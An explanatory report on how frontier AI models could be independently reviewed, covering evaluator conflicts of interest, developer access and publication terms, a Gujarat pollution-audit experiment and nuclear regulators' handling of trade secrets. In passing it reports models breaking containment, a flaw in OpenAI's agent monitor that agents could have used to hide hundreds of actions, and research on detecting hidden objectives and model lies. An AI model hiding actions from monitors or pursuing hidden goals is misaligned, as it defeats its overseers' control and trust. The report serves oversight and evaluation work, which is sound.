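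A panel can move faster when it has to. On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. By late November, its members had contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken containment. Salaried officials handled the requests, an arrangement that suits academics with teaching duties. For urgent releases, a board could keep three members on call each month and have the full panel review their reasoning later.

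The hardest drawback to reduce is that academics are less familiar with methods that developers don't publish. Tucker and colleagues noted that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. Panel members with no industry ties would also depend on developers' evidence if they saw only what companies chose to release.

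Zenner's remedy was to appoint people who had found dangerous capabilities in models while working outside the companies, including researchers in their twenties and thirties who still run experiments themselves. Younger researchers know current methods better than most senior professors, but are more likely to be looking for their next job. A board could pair them with tenured academics, who have less to fear from a developer, and pay both for enough time to check the evidence.

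## Hiring outside evaluation organisations

A panel of professors that meets a few times a year can't spend weeks testing an unreleased model. Boards and developers can hire an evaluation organisation to do this work with full-time staff and tests it has already tried on other models. But the organisation may have conflicts of interest that its staff's personal declarations wouldn't show.

Developers also gain from outside testing. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had a researcher at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its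 working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Outsiders can also review a method without repeating the work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its approach. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company says it changed the final procedure in response and explained why it rejected some of the advice.

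Illinois will soon require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developers will still choose and pay the auditor themselves.

### Fees and other business

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million for an assessment and hopes to do four more for the same developer. A harsh report wouldn't affect the first fee, but it could cost the evaluator $8 million in later work.

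Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as auditors do in older industries. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for a fair market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also turns down separate grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. These rules address the most obvious ways to buy a favourable report, but Apollo still relies on the organisations it evaluates to hire it.

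An evaluator's parent company may earn far more from a developer than the evaluator does. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture and that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator.

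Anthropic has since published criteria for independence in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it could meet these criteria and still lose a lot of business if Faculty found Claude unsafe. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". His staff may well work separately from the consultants who promote Claude, but both belong to the same company. A board should therefore ask how much an evaluator's whole corporate group earns from a developer.

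### METR's funding and its need for access

METR takes neither fees from AI companies nor donations from their employees. Its donation page also rules out gifts made "at the direction of" those employees, who could otherwise ask a charitable fund to give the money. Read literally, though, the rule doesn't cover people who have left a developer but still own its shares.

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Neither tie gives METR a reason to favour a developer, but a board that wants METR's second opinion on the institute's findings should know that the institute is a donor. METR's conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments.

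An evaluator that accepts no money from developers still has a conflict of interest if it uses their models for free. METR uses this free access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew it over a disputed assessment could disrupt unrelated work. If such an evaluator had a $20 million budget and received another $5 million worth of free model use, a fifth of its resources would come from the companies it reviews.

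METR has relied on developers' cooperation for most of its reports on particular models. By November 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, 12 of which METR had produced in partnership with the developer. The other three concerned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can also test American models after their release, but that is too late to advise a board on whether to allow it.

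METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with these companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. It rarely contested redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

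Leaving out a weak claim is good editing. METR made a more serious concession when it agreed that any company could withdraw without the public being told, until that company approved the use of its confidential information. The company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers would not have known it had taken part. All four companies stayed, and METR stands by its conclusions.

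### The agreements of late 2026

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on both companies' announcements, Reuters' reporting on Anthropic, and the terms that the blogger Zvi quotes from OpenAI and Apollo. The payment column shows each side's general policy, which may differ from the terms of a particular agreement.

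| Evaluator | Chosen by | Team and duration | Payment | Access | People the developer must approve | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | More limited than METR's | Unclear | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators |
| METR | Anthropic | Six people; duration unclear | METR accepts none | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged files and model architecture | Unclear | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
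| METR | OpenAI | Unclear | METR accepts none | Versions of the model and records from one large training run | Unclear | OpenAI normally redacts confidential information; evaluators can say if the redactions were major |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Apollo normally charges a market rate | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Staff whom Apollo interviews | Two reports; OpenAI can't seek redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
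| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | OpenAI offers payment | Selected models, and OpenAI's tests of whether they behave as intended | Staff whom Transluce consults | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI offers payment | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

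METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but with very different access. At Anthropic it can use most of the systems that the company's own risk assessors use, while at OpenAI the first phase covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR proposed. Since METR does the work at both companies, a lack of expertise can't explain the difference. METR can at least set its own priorities at OpenAI within the agreed limits.

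Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an independent review, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Zvi compares it to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a board shouldn't count it as an outside opinion on whether to release them.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. A developer has reasonable security concerns about who enters its offices, but it could also use this power to keep out a well-known critic. A board could let developers object to a reviewer only on stated grounds, such as a pending job offer from a rival, and then decide whether the objection was valid.

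### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September, after Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give them "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

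If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule would make it hard for an employee to report a problem in confidence. Von Arx said that conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators what they have missed.

Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said in a statement quoted by Zvi that he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He said that he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a dispute with his former employer, but the published terms support his account of how limited the access was.

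OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

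Industry standards are lacking, but OpenAI didn't need them to keep this promise because it already knows what access its employees have. The agreements are still worth having. Even some critics call them reasonable first steps, and Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, which outsiders could not determine from a public product.

### Who controls the report

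Until recently, developers could usually stop an evaluator from publishing. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require written approval before an evaluator publishes research from its work. They define both the evaluator's results and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. Under such a contract, readers may not learn what was removed or what the evaluator had agreed to leave out.

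METR was still working under a similar arrangement in June 2026, when it disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post (METR, 2026). OpenAI received a 61-page report on the test of its monitoring that summer, and the public received a broad summary. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

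The two nonprofits also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They told readers that they had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had removed no other important material. They worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and Reuters reports that this worry affected how they wrote and edited the report. An evaluator can therefore hold back criticism even when the developer has no formal veto.

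In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of the full text.

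One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic has since described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third tier, which METR has, adds access similar to an employee's.

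A new evaluator may need time to learn which details are dangerous to publish, so some supervision at first is reasonable. But Anthropic decides when an evaluator can publish without its approval, which gives the evaluator a reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic can still block its reports. A board could remove this incentive by ending the developer's power to approve reports after a fixed date or number of completed reviews.

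Evaluators published their minimum conditions in September in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation most directly addresses the fear of losing access. None of these conditions would address an evaluator's commercial ties, since a consulting firm could control its own report and still want to protect its other business with the developer. A board needs a separate rule for that, such as the Illinois ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

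Anthropic's agreement with METR soon produced a difficult case. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded, with wide uncertainty, that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore knew evidence was missing but couldn't check whether it supported METR's conclusions.

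The main finding was also close to what Anthropic had been saying, so its publication is only weak evidence that METR could publish something the company wanted to hide. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in her own comments, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company that controlled what its evaluators said would probably have preferred to announce that itself, if at all.

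### What happened when auditors stopped depending on factories

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Factories used to choose and pay these auditors, much as AI developers do now. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories, of which roughly half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

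1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers to make factories pass.

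In the reformed group, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so a lack of skill alone can't explain the false reports under the old one. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

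The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, because an auditor who invented a reading could now be caught. AI evaluations are harder to check than chimney readings, because two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A second team could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests and read some of the same records.

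Gujarat's auditors had also been falsifying simple measurements, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. Any bias among AI evaluators is more likely to affect which questions they pursue and how firmly they word the answers. The same incentives could still influence them, and the effects would be harder to detect.

### Who should choose and pay

A common fund is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's central payments. Developers would pay a levy into it, as in the shared assessment fund proposal mentioned earlier, and the fund would pay the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company with revenue at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and $50 million from one with $50 billion. If a six-person team costs $3 million a year, the larger sum would pay for 16 teams, more than the field could currently supply.

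If a fund let each developer pick its own evaluator, much of the conflict of interest would remain, because lenient evaluators would get more work. The fund would have to choose the evaluators itself, and developers should have no seats on the body that chooses. The fund would also need a way to get evaluators access to models, since a developer could pay its levy and still refuse to share a model.

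A government could solve the access problem by law and assign evaluators itself. The bills and laws on independent verification mostly don't go that far. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that, under these frameworks, developers would typically select and pay the licensed organisations that certify them. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire such an organisation. A Connecticut pilot lets the state approve up to five, whose certificates would help developers in court but not protect them completely.

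Random assignment would work less well with five organisations than with Gujarat's larger pool of auditors. If two had to recuse themselves because of ties to the developer, the developer could try to stay on good terms with all of the remaining three. Each newly assigned team would also have to learn how the company's systems work. Assignments of two or three years would make this less frequent, but the team would develop a closer relationship with the developer.

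Having the government assign evaluators also creates political conflicts of interest. An administration that can remove the head of its testing centre within a week could give a favoured developer a friendly evaluator, or send a hostile one to a company it disliked. A public lottery among qualified organisations without conflicts would prevent both. Officials would still decide who qualified, so they should publish their criteria and their reasons for rejecting any organisation.

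AI Frontiers argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a financial reason to hire a rigorous evaluator. It would also have a reason not to exaggerate the danger, because a rival could then offer the developer a cheaper policy. Neither a levy nor government assignment gives the person choosing the evaluator such a direct stake in an accurate evaluation.

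But the policy's maximum payout limits the insurer's stake. If a policy covers up to $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer pays 1% of the cost and has little financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a far larger one. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to estimate the odds from. A developer could look for the insurer with the least demanding evaluator, and the insurer might keep the report to itself. Insurance is therefore better suited to common, moderate harms than to the catastrophes that most concern a frontier review board.

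A board that can't wait for legislation could copy much of the Gujarat design in its contracts. It could choose the evaluator, pay a fixed fee from its own budget, and hire a second team to repeat some of the work. It should get the developer's written agreement on access and publication before naming the evaluator, so that the developer can't offer better terms to an evaluator it prefers.

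## How nuclear regulators review proprietary reactor designs

Companies need permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a commercial power reactor in the United States. AI evaluators have to negotiate for access to a model, but a reactor company that withholds part of its design from the NRC risks not getting approval. The agency therefore routinely receives trade secrets and has detailed rules on who may read them. It also has to find reviewers in a field where most experts have worked for a reactor company, a utility or a government laboratory.

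In May 2025, for example, the NRC gave a standard design approval to NuScale Power's US460, which combines six small reactors that each produce 77 megawatts of electricity. The agency's staff will normally rely on their findings about the design when someone applies to build it, but the approval alone doesn't let anyone start construction.

### NuScale's application from draft to approval

In 2022, before applying, NuScale put a draft of its application in its electronic reading room, a secure website that it controls. NRC staff checked the draft for missing information and for problems that might complicate the review (NRC, 2022). NuScale submitted the last part of the application on 31 December 2022. The NRC asked for more information and accepted the application for review seven months later, according to its *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents*.

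The staff then wrote a draft safety evaluation, which their managers checked. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of part-time experts who advise the commissioners independently of the staff, reviewed the draft next. NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review* puts the approval two months ahead of schedule. The review took less than two years from acceptance, as Power Magazine reported, but almost 29 months from NuScale's final submission.

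### How a company claims a trade secret

Documents that companies send the NRC for licensing are public unless there is a good reason to withhold them, under section 2.390 of title 10 (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, as of July 2026). To keep information secret, a company must mark every page that contains it and send an affidavit, a sworn statement that gives the location of each secret and the reason for withholding it. A senior manager must sign the affidavit on behalf of whoever owns the information. When NuScale submitted a study of how its reactor would behave in an earthquake, its supplier Framatome therefore had to send an affidavit too (NRC, *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure for NuScale Power, LLC*, 2023).

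The NRC checks whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether companies usually do so, and whether the information is already public. The NRC may disclose even a genuine trade secret, because it also weighs the company's interest against the public's right to know the basis for a decision.

The July text required companies to state the harm that disclosure would cause. In August the NRC published a rule that drops this requirement, noting that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar test in 2019. The rule was due to take effect on 26 October unless the agency received significant objections (NRC, 2026). The agency called the change administrative, but it makes secrecy claims easier to file and harder to challenge, because companies don't have to describe a harm that others could dispute.

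NuScale normally submits a sensitive report in two versions, a full text for the NRC's reviewers and a public copy with the secrets removed. It did this for its analysis of possible accidents, one of the most important chapters of the application, according to NRC's *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure for NuScale Power, LLC* (2023). NuScale puts double braces around secret passages, so readers of the public copy can see where something is missing. An AI board could ask developers for both versions, marked the same way, so that a company couldn't remove an awkward finding without showing that something had been removed.

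A company can ask the NRC to return a document, but the agency keeps any document it has based a decision on or given to an advisory committee. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, could withdraw without the public being told, even after METR had started work.

### Audits in the company's reading room

Much of the detail behind a reactor design never enters the NRC's files. The staff examine it in audits, where they can read the company's calculations and question its engineers. NRC's *Audit Plan for the Staff Review* (2024) scheduled one such audit of NuScale's US460 from 18 September 2024 to 28 February 2025. The agency issued the written plan seven weeks after the audit had begun. According to the NRC's report on the audit, the staff held video calls, read documents in the electronic reading room, and met a few times at NuScale's offices in Maryland and Oregon.

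The public generally can't request a document that NRC staff have read in a reading room but never copied. This lets companies be open with the staff, but it could also hide the real basis for an approval. So the staff ask companies to file the material that the staff's findings depend on. In December 2024, NuScale submitted a set of audit answers at the agency's request (NuScale, 2024). Some of its other answers came in secret and public versions, and export-control law restricted who could see a few of them (NuScale, 2024).

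The NRC's final safety evaluation also lists the dates of the staff's formal questions and NuScale's replies, as the agency explains in the first chapter. Reviewers on an AI board could similarly look through a developer's internal records during the review, then require a permanent copy of anything they relied on.

### Closed meetings and protective orders

The advisory committee normally meets in public but closes part of a meeting when members need to discuss a trade secret. Staff meetings with companies can also be partly closed. In October 2022, NuScale sent slides about tests of its steam generators for a closed session, and NRC's *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure for NuScale Power, LLC* (2022) records that the agency published a copy without the secrets.

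Outsiders already knew that the steam generators were a concern. The staff and the committee supported approval of NuScale's earlier design in 2020, but the staff left three questions open for a later application, including whether the steam generator tubes would stay intact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. The public could therefore follow which safety questions remained open without seeing the engineering details.

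People who formally oppose a licence can sometimes see the proprietary details too. The NRC can let the parties to a hearing read trade secrets under a protective order, which limits how they may use the information, and can close the hearing while they discuss it. But a standard design approval involves no such hearing, so an opponent of the US460 would have to wait until a company applied to build one.

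The NRC's new hearing rules set strict deadlines and reduce what each side must disclose in cases announced on or after 3 December 2026. NRC staff no longer have to assemble a file of relevant documents for the hearing, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). However, the NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt local groups that can't afford a lawyer.

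### Safeguards information

Safeguards information is detailed information about how a nuclear site protects itself against theft and sabotage, including its alarm systems and guards' response plans. It isn't classified, but the NRC controls it more strictly than a trade secret. A company may publish its own trade secrets but not safeguards information, and anyone who leaks safeguards information can face criminal penalties.

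A person normally has to pass a background check and have a need to know before seeing safeguards information. The check covers fingerprints, any criminal record, education, past jobs and references. A person has a need to know if they can't do a particular task without the information. An engineer reviewing cooling pumps doesn't need to know where the guards stand, even if she has passed the check.

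| Reader | Trade secrets | Safeguards information |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff on the case | Full reports and the company's reading room | Only after a background check, and if their task requires it |
| Advisory committee members | Full reports and closed sessions | Same conditions |
| Outside contractors | What they need, under a protective agreement | Same conditions |
| Parties to a hearing | What the NRC allows, under a protective order | Same conditions, plus a protective order |
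| The public | Copies with the secrets removed | Nothing |

AI review boards will also handle both trade secrets and security-sensitive information. A developer's training method is valuable mainly to its competitors, while a description of how to steal its model weights would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

### Finding reviewers in a small industry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has fewer than 3,000 employees, and its own engineers do most of the reviewing. Staff in designated posts, their spouses and their minor children may not own securities in companies on a list the NRC publishes, which includes reactor owners and suppliers. The ban covers holdings of any size, without the $15,000 exemption that other federal employees get. An AI board could easily make a similar list, because there are few frontier developers, but it would have to decide whether to include those developers'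 largest suppliers and investors.

The advisory committee brings in people who would not take a full-time government job. Members spend about 100 days a year on its work, and the NRC can pay them for at most 130, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026). Despite that title, the members are paid. Nine members working 100 days each provide about as much labour as four full-time employees, so the committee can't repeat the staff's review and has to choose a few questions to examine closely.

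Candidates for the committee need a security clearance, and the NRC may ask them to sell shares or give up contracts before it appoints them. Members who have worked on a design stay out of the committee's deliberations on it. Because the committee has nine members, it can lose its only specialist in a subject this way. It can call on consultants for the missing expertise, but they don't vote.

Some members also have ties to the NRC itself. One member, whose appointment the NRC announced in January 2026, had spent seven years at the agency and written some of its guidance on earthquakes. She is well qualified to judge an earthquake analysis, but less likely than an outsider to question the guidance behind it. A conflict-of-interest form that covered only companies would not reveal her ties to the NRC.

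The NRC hires the Department of Energy's national laboratories when its own staff lack the time or knowledge. The laboratories employ some of the country's best reactor specialists, but they also work with the companies that design reactors. NuScale's technology came partly from research at a national laboratory in Idaho, and its first customers planned to build a plant on that laboratory's site but cancelled the project in 2023.

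Federal law requires contractors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to disclose other work that could make their advice less objective. If there is a conflict of interest, the NRC must avoid or reduce it, for example by giving the NRC work to another laboratory. Since 2005, the law has also let the NRC use a national laboratory whose conflict it can't reduce, if the agency finds adequate justification.

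### Who pays for a review

Congress sets the NRC's budget, but the agency recovers most of it from the companies it regulates. Applicants pay by the hour for their own reviews, and licence holders also pay annual fees. The standard rate in the 2025 financial year was $318 an hour. Since October 2025, advanced reactor applicants have paid $148 an hour. For example, a 100,000-hour review would cost $31.8 million at the standard rate and $14.8 million at the lower one.

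Industry money creates less of a conflict for a nuclear regulator than for a private AI evaluator. NuScale has to pay whether or not the staff approve its design, and it can't take its business to a more lenient regulator. Hourly billing does give the agency a reason to ask too many questions, which is one of the industry's complaints. The company's own costs can be much larger than the fees. NuScale has said it spent more than $500 million and 2 million labor hours on the application for its earlier design.

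### Whether the NRC is too slow or too friendly

Critics have accused the NRC both of obstructing the nuclear industry and of serving it. When the agency proposed letting applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department projects, supporters including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission described the usual route to a licence as slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. NuScale's experience partly supports their complaint. The company applied for certification of its earlier design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The review of its later design, the US460, took far less time, but the US460 was partly based on the earlier design, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the agency has become.

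When Barack Obama was running for president in 2007, he said that the nuclear industry had captured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress had created the agency in 1974 because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power. People still move between the NRC and the industry. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, ran the NRC's reactor office, left to work for the nuclear operator Southern Nuclear, and returned. At a conference in March, he defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning the start of construction on projects the NRC has licensed, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

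Nieh also stressed safety and the NRC's independence. Someone who has worked for an operator may know better than most where safety is weak. But a regulator that measures its success by reactor construction has a reason to approve designs, even if none of its staff owns shares in the companies it regulates. An AI board would have the same problem if its funders judged it by how quickly companies released products.

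Secrecy makes accusations about a review hard to test. Opponents of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule on reused data, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that classified military information could support a civilian licence that outsiders couldn't check. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and it added wording to confirm that its safety standards hadn't changed. This response addresses the standards but doesn't let the public see the data.

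### The 2024 law and the 2025 order

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to work more efficiently and lowered fees for advanced reactor applicants. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Nieh said the act had saved about $6 million and 30 full-time posts in licensing, and $9 million and 40 posts in oversight, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. The administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly $80 million and, according to FedScoop, almost 200 staff.

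Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows. He also said it was meeting its faster deadlines partly because it was reviewing applications roughly one at a time. His colleague Douglas Weaver answered that the agency was changing how it licenses reactors, not just asking fewer people to do the old work faster. The main test of the agency's capacity will come when it receives applications for several new kinds of reactor at once. AI boards could face simultaneous reviews from the start, because competing developers often release models within weeks of each other.

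In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner whose term had four years left, without giving a cause. A letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September counts 27 rule changes under the order, questions whether the agency has assessed their combined effect on safety, and asks for the formal dissents that staff have filed. The NRC has a procedure for recording such dissents, and an AI board would need one too if its managers could overrule its specialists.

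The order also told the NRC to reduce the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the rule the agency published in November to do this. The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or carry out its regular reviews of the agency's safety research. It would also lose the right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

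The case for a narrower committee is reasonable. When the committee reviewed NuScale's earlier design, it chose to concentrate on the most critical issues, and Margaret Doane, then the NRC's senior staff official, said this helped the staff. The committee's current chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The law caps membership at 15, and the rule sets a minimum of seven.

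The expected savings are small, at less than $400,000 a year. A committee of seven that lost two members to recusal would have five people to cover every branch of reactor engineering. The rule also directs the committee to "novel or noteworthy" matters, but some dangerous mistakes occur in familiar equipment. NRC's *July 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting* (2026) shows that the committee was still deciding which documents to review at that meeting. It would lose much of its independence if the staff whose work it checks made that choice instead.

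### What AI reviewers lack

The NRC's access depends on its power to refuse a licence. NuScale disclosed its trade secrets to the NRC because it couldn't sell a reactor otherwise, and the affidavits and reading rooms only made disclosure easier. Most AI reviewers outside the European Commission have no such power. They can write the NRC's confidentiality procedures into a contract, but they can't block a model's release if the developer stops cooperating.

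Nuclear engineers also agree on much of what a reviewer should check. If a pipe breaks and a conventional reactor loses cooling water, NRC rules generally require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). NRC staff can calculate the temperature themselves and compare their result with the company's. AI reviewers have no agreed limit on how often a model may try to deceive its users and no standard way to measure such attempts, which makes a biased review harder to spot.

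Reactor designs change during a review, but slowly and on the record. NuScale filed its application in January 2023 and revised it that autumn and again in April 2025, about six weeks before approval. OpenAI released GPT-4 and several successors over the same period. An AI board can't spend 29 months reviewing one model, but it could require the developer to submit a numbered version and report every later change. If a change affected a safeguard or added a dangerous capability, the developer would have to resubmit the model before releasing it.

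## Confidentiality agreements and security clearance for AI reviewers

Most AI companies can choose who sees their files, whereas an applicant must open its files to get a nuclear licence. Confidentiality agreements mainly protect a company's secrets, while security clearance protects a government's. Both affect who can serve on a review board and what members can tell the public afterwards.

### How much access each question needs

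Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access in proportion to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it aims to provide. A board can choose among four arrangements:

- Results only: the developer hands over test results and a description of how it got them.
- Supervised queries: reviewers send questions to the model through the developer's interface, and the developer can record them.
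- On-site work: reviewers read records and interview staff at the developer's offices.
- A secure computing environment: reviewers run their own programs on the model or its data inside a locked system, and someone checks the output before it leaves. National statistics offices let researchers analyse confidential records this way.

The table pairs common questions with the least intrusive access likely to answer them. The pairings are judgements, and a surprising answer may justify the next, more intrusive level of access.

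| Question | Material | Least intrusive access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer choose a sensible test? | Test design and scores | Results only |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | The model's answers | Supervised queries |
| Could a thief copy the weights? | Security records | On-site work |
| Does the model lie or hide a goal? | Its internal calculations | Secure computing environment |
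| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training methods and data | On-site work, with a secure environment for searching the data |
| What happened in an incident? | Complete logs | On-site work |
| How much could the model help with a biological or cyber attack? | Hazardous answers | Results only for most members; one or two specialists read the answers |

None of these questions requires reviewers to take away a copy of the weights.

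A reviewer can learn a fair amount from documents alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of AI developers, gives the example of a biological weapons test that actually measures general knowledge of microbiology. A specialist could spot that from the test's design. But the design won't reveal mistakes in how the test was run. To find those, reviewers may have to repeat the test on a nearly identical model.

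For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR queried the final model and a "railfree" version through OpenAI's interface. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Goyal and colleagues point out that even queries carry some risk for a developer, because people can use them to extract training data or to train an imitation of the model.

Deeper access to a model is most useful when its answers may be misleading. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In their own experiment on detecting lies by four large language models, only the first layer of internal access was crucial. When they tried the detectors on unfamiliar types of lie, more access didn't always help, but more computing power did. A board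 that can't get complete access to a model's internals might therefore settle for that first layer and ask for more computing time.

Incident reviewers need the original records, because the company may have missed something in its summary. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days investigating the Hugging Face attack but took six, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps.

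### Non-disclosure agreements, devices and clean teams

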